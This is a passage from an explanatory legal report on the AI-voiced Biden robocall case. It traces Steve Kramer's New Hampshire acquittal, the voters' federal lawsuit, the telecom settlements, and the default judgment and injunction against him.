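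If the Justice Department sues Kramer, it will have to prove the case from the beginning. The FCC's findings will carry no weight, so his failure to answer the notice in 2024 should matter much less. Courts in the Fifth Circuit, which covers his home city of New Orleans, used to limit these trials to the facts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026). A defendant can now also contest the FCC's reading of the law. Kramer could argue, for example, that a stunt intended to expose the dangers of AI does not amount to an intent to defraud. He would find it harder to dispute what he did, because the government has his emails and a recorded interview in which he described choosing the number.

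The government's position against Lingo is much stronger. The company agreed to treat its $1 million penalty as a debt and gave up its right to a new trial. If it missed an instalment, the whole unpaid balance would fall due at once, with interest. Lingo also needs the FCC's authorisation for some of its business, which gave it a reason to settle that Kramer, a political consultant, did not have.

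The Justice Department may decide not to sue Kramer for the fine. It has to weigh the evidence and its other priorities, and by mid-2026 it had not published a policy on such cases, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement* (2026). Jury trials in collection suits have also been rare. Thomas noted that no carrier had ever received one by the time AT&T and Verizon paid, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOTUS Delivers 8-1 Blow to AT&T, Verizon in $100M FCC Case* (2026). The department has five years from the date of the order, until September 2029, to sue Kramer.

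## Why did a jury acquit Kramer when a federal court ruled against him?

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for two state crimes and had to prove them beyond a reasonable doubt. He testified in his own defence, and the jury acquitted him. The voters who took him to federal court sued under different laws with a lower standard of proof, and they won by default because he never responded.

### The charges

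On 23 May 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice announced 26 charges against Kramer. For each of 13 voters who had received the call, it charged him with a felony, voter suppression, and a misdemeanour, impersonating a candidate. It brought the charges in the four counties where those voters lived. Kramer posted $10,000 cash bail on the six Belknap County charges on 5 June, according to Belknap Superior Court's *Case Summary* (2024).

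The county cases later became a single trial in Belknap County Superior Court, with 11 counts of each offence, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. The counts covered two fewer voters than the original announcement. In their trial coverage, neither NHPR nor the Associated Press explained the difference.

The New Hampshire General Court's voter-suppression statute, *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression*, prohibits "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" with fraudulent, deceptive, misleading or spurious information. Prosecutors had to show that Kramer knowingly tried to keep people from voting by using such information, but not that anyone stayed home. Each count carried up to seven years in prison.

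The other statute, New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates*, applies to a person who places a phone call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office" during the call. The maximum sentence was a year in jail per count. The law dates from 2003, and its wording fits someone who impersonates a candidate on the phone better than a consultant who orders a recording and hires a company to play it. Prosecutors therefore alleged that Kramer was legally accountable for what others did on his behalf.

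### Was it a real election?

The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the primary calendar and threatened not to seat its delegates at the national convention, though it later relented. Kramer's lawyers argued that this made the primary a meaningless straw poll, so the voter-suppression law did not apply.

Prosecutors asked Judge Elizabeth Leonard to keep that argument out of the trial as irrelevant and confusing. She refused in March 2025 because the DNC's actions and Kramer's understanding of them could help show his motive and intent. But she granted their request to accept as fact that the state had held its presidential primary, as defined by law, on 23 January 2024. Jurors would hear this but not have to accept it, according to *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (Ramer, 2025).

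The straw-poll argument was weak as a reading of the statute. The DNC could decide what to do with the delegates, but the state ran the election, and the statute refers to voting without requiring a party's approval. The argument was stronger on intent, because if Kramer believed the votes would not count, he could say he had not meant to deprive anyone of a vote. But the script did little to support that claim, since it did not mention the DNC or the delegates, unless "when our votes count" hinted at them.

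### The trial

The trial opened in Laconia on 5 June 2025. Assistant Attorney General Brendan O'Donnell called the robocall "a brazen attack" on the integrity of the primary. The prosecution argued that "save your vote" suggested that voting in January would stop people from voting in November. Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, replied that the message never told anyone not to vote. The first half-dozen prosecution witnesses contradicted him. "How else would one take it?" asked Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call.

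On the impersonation charges, Reid argued that the message did not include Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. The first argument seems weak, because the recording was made to sound like Biden and used his catchphrase. The second was stronger, because the statute covers only a false claim to be "a candidate for office" and Biden was not on the New Hampshire ballot. But he was running for re-election, and his supporters were openly seeking write-in votes for him.

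O'Donnell also argued that Kramer had tried to hide his role. He told the jury that Kramer had paid Carpenter through his father's account, had made up a client's name in an email to a company involved in the calls, and had not contacted the authorities until Carpenter exposed him.

The defence called New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, to question him about the primary (Litterst, *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused*). The state Democratic Party's chair also testified (WMUR, *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls*, 2025).

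Kathy Sullivan testified on 11 June that Kramer had phoned her months after the robocall and said he had used her number because he knew she would contact law enforcement and the media. That supports the more favourable reading of his remark to investigators that she "would blow it up", although by then he had a reason to give that explanation. Sullivan did not believe him. She testified that he seemed to be trying to convince her he had done a "defensible, good thing", according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*.

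Kramer testified the same day. He said he had been getting frequent calls from people using AI in campaigns, was worried about the lack of regulation, and made a New Year's resolution to act on it. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he recalled thinking. He said he picked New Hampshire for the media attention before the primary, then corrected himself and called it the "preference event". He said he had no regrets and had probably spurred AI regulation in several states.

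According to the background facts in a March 2025 order from the voters' lawsuit, Kramer first asked an associate in November 2023 about an AI recording of Biden. If that is right, the plan cannot have started with the resolution.

Kramer's motive also did not settle the legal question, because a person can mislead voters in order to warn the public about such deception. That kind of demonstration works only if the message can fool people. Reid had also given the jury another purpose, describing the robocall as Kramer's "opinion and commentary" on the DNC's treatment of New Hampshire.

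### The verdict

On 13 June the jury found Kramer not guilty on all 22 counts. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, wrote that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence's arguments, but she, WMUR and NHPR quoted no jurors. The verdict did not include reasons. It means that the prosecution failed to prove every element of either crime beyond a reasonable doubt. It does not mean that the jury found the primary meaningless or the calls harmless.

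Attorney General John Formella thanked the jurors and said his office's commitment to enforcing election laws "remains steadfast". He promised to keep working on the challenges AI poses.

By then, New Hampshire had passed two relevant laws, both in 2024. House Bill 1596 requires disclosure of deceptive AI-generated content in political advertising. House Bill 1432 makes some harmful uses of deepfakes a crime and lets the people depicted sue. Prosecutors could not have charged Kramer under either one, because he sent the calls before the laws existed.

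### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that encourages people to vote, had sued in federal court on 14 March 2024, two months before the indictments. Its New Hampshire branch and three voters, Nancy Marashio, James Fieseher and Patricia Gingrich, joined the suit. All three voters had received the call on a home landline, realised it was fake and voted anyway. The defendants were Kramer, Lingo, Life and, in the amended complaint, Voice Broadcasting.

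The plaintiffs made four claims:

- **Voting Rights Act, Section 11(b):** The defendants had intimidated, threatened or coerced people for voting, or had attempted to.
- **TCPA:** They had played an artificial or prerecorded voice to home phones without consent.
- **New Hampshire's law on recorded political messages:** The recording did not say, within its first 30 seconds, on whose behalf the call was made and who had paid for it.
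- **New Hampshire's law on the origin of campaign calls:** They had knowingly misrepresented where the call came from, which includes showing a false caller ID.

The Voting Rights Act claim was the most disputed. In July 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice supported the plaintiffs on the legal questions. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024) argued that private parties can sue under Section 11(b) and that a robocall can violate it, depending on the content and context. It also argued that plaintiffs need not prove a racial motive or show that anyone refrained from voting. The department took no position on the facts.

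### Is a lie about voting a threat?

Life and Voice Broadcasting asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the call was at most misinformation and that misinformation alone does not violate the Voting Rights Act. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), a free-speech advocacy group, made the same case in a friend-of-the-court brief. The foundation warned that the plaintiffs would turn a ban on true threats into a federal ban on false or misleading political speech, and pointed out that the complaint named nobody who had felt threatened. It also argued that Section 11(b) did not cover this particular primary.

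Judge Steven McAuliffe refused to dismiss the case on 26 March 2025. He drew on a New York federal court's rulings about the 2020 robocalls by Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman. Under those rulings, intimidation includes any message that a reasonable recipient, knowing the context, would take as a threat of injury, physical or not, meant to deter voting. McAuliffe found two threats in the Biden call: that people who voted in the primary would lose or dilute their vote in November, and that they would undermine Biden's re-election. The three voters saw through the call, but the Act also covers attempts, including "clumsy and unsuccessful" ones.

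The ruling stretches the idea of a threat. The arrest and debt collection in Wohl and Burkman's calls were things other people would do to the voter. Kramer's call described a false consequence of voting, and nobody in it threatened to do anything. Losing a vote is at least a kind of personal injury, but the claim that voting "only enables the Republicans" is much harder to call a threat, since campaigns routinely tell people that a vote will help the other side. McAuliffe was also deciding only whether the complaint, if its facts were true, described a plausible violation. The plaintiffs would still have had to prove their case at trial.

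The companies answered the TCPA claim by invoking the landline exemption for political calls. Even exempt calls must offer an automated opt-out, and directing people to Kathy Sullivan's phone plainly did not meet that requirement, so McAuliffe did not decide whether these calls qualified for the exemption.

The next day he denied a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the defendants while the case continued. He wrote that the plaintiffs had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without one, and that their request was too vague.

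### The companies settle

Lingo left the case on the same day as McAuliffe's first ruling. The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) permanently ended the claims against Lingo, and each side bore its own costs. The settlement terms are confidential, according to Free Speech For People (2025), the advocacy group that represented the plaintiffs.

Life and Voice Broadcasting settled in May through a public, court-approved judgment. They acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters", promised not to intimidate voters themselves, and agreed to adopt a plan to keep such messages off their systems (League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025)). The League dates the approval to 29 May, while Democracy Docket's *New Hampshire Robocall Voter Intimidation Challenge* gives 23 May.

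Kramer was the only remaining defendant. The court had declared him in default in August 2024, after the plaintiffs showed that they had served him with the complaint despite what the court called his apparent efforts to avoid service. He also missed a hearing on 9 September 2025.

### Judgment by default

A defendant in default concedes the facts alleged in the complaint. The judge still checks whether those facts amount to a violation of the law, but hears no evidence or argument from the defendant. On 17 October 2025, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended judgment against Kramer on all four claims (*Report and Recommendation*, 2025).

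She calculated the damages from amounts set by statute. Each voter was due $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. Saint-Marc tripled the total because Kramer had acted willfully and knowingly:

($500 + $1,000 + $1,000) × 3 = $7,500

That came to $22,500 for three voters. As evidence of willfulness, she relied on the FCC's forfeiture order, which she called persuasive. Kramer had contested neither that order nor the lawsuit.

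The plaintiffs originally sought a nationwide ban on AI robocalls that impersonated anybody without written consent, on spoofed calls and texts, and on mass communications that broke any applicable law. Their final proposal still included a general order to obey the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and the state election laws. Saint-Marc rejected that part because an injunction must describe the forbidden acts in enough detail for a person to know what would put him in contempt of court.

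She wrote a narrower order, limited to elections and politics but covering the whole country. Kramer may not run deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate voters, show misleading caller ID on election calls, or misrepresent the origin of campaign calls. Any recorded political message he sends must identify its sponsor and whoever paid for it. He also may not use an automated dialling system to make election calls with recordings in which people convincingly seem to say things they never said, unless those people consent.

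The ban on fake recordings may not cover calls to a list of voters, such as the one Kramer supplied. It uses the TCPA's definition of an automated dialling system, which the Supreme Court limited in 2021 to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. The other prohibitions would still apply to a repeat of the 2024 calls, which showed a false number and did not identify their sponsor.

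Kramer filed no objection, so he lost the right to appeal. McAuliffe approved the recommendations in a short order dated 20 November 2025, though the League and AP both dated the ruling Friday 21 November.

### Would Kramer have lost if he had shown up?

Saint-Marc wrote in a footnote that the acquittal did not block the lawsuit because the civil claims arose under different statutes and had to be proved only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they were more likely true than not. A criminal jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, even if it thinks the charges are probably true.

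The difference between the statutes probably mattered more than the standard of proof. Three of the four civil claims involved violations that prosecutors had not charged, and those claims did not depend on whether Kramer meant to stop people from voting or whether the primary was a real election. He had sent a recording to people's homes without naming himself, under a number he knew was Sullivan's, and he had admitted most of this in a recorded interview. A jury that believed he meant the call as a warning could still have found him liable on those claims. The state's law on the origin of campaign calls applied whether or not Biden was a candidate, because it covers calls containing information about any candidate or party, and this one mentioned both Donald Trump and the Democrats.

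The Voting Rights Act claim was the closest to the criminal case, and Kramer could have mounted a serious defense against it. He could have argued that deception is not intimidation and that private parties cannot sue under Section 11(b). Courts disagree about whether private parties can sue, and Saint-Marc assumed that they can without deciding the question. Winning on this claim would not have reduced the damages, which came entirely from the TCPA and the state laws.

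The League of Women Voters called the judgment a "critical precedent", but it is a weak one for future voter-intimidation cases because nobody argued the other side. McAuliffe's ruling of March 2025 is more useful for those cases because the companies contested it.

### Kramer's response

On 25 November Kramer told AP that he would not pay the three voters and called the lawsuit a publicity stunt. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email. But the court had declared him in default more than nine months before the jury's verdict, so the acquittal cannot explain why he ignored the case at first.

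Refusing to pay this court judgment is riskier for Kramer than refusing to pay the FCC's fine, because the plaintiffs can use the courts to collect. He could also be held in contempt if he violates the injunction. Courtney Hostetler of Free Speech For People said the plaintiffs would explore further action if he did not pay. There appear to be no public reports since then of a payment or an attempt to collect.
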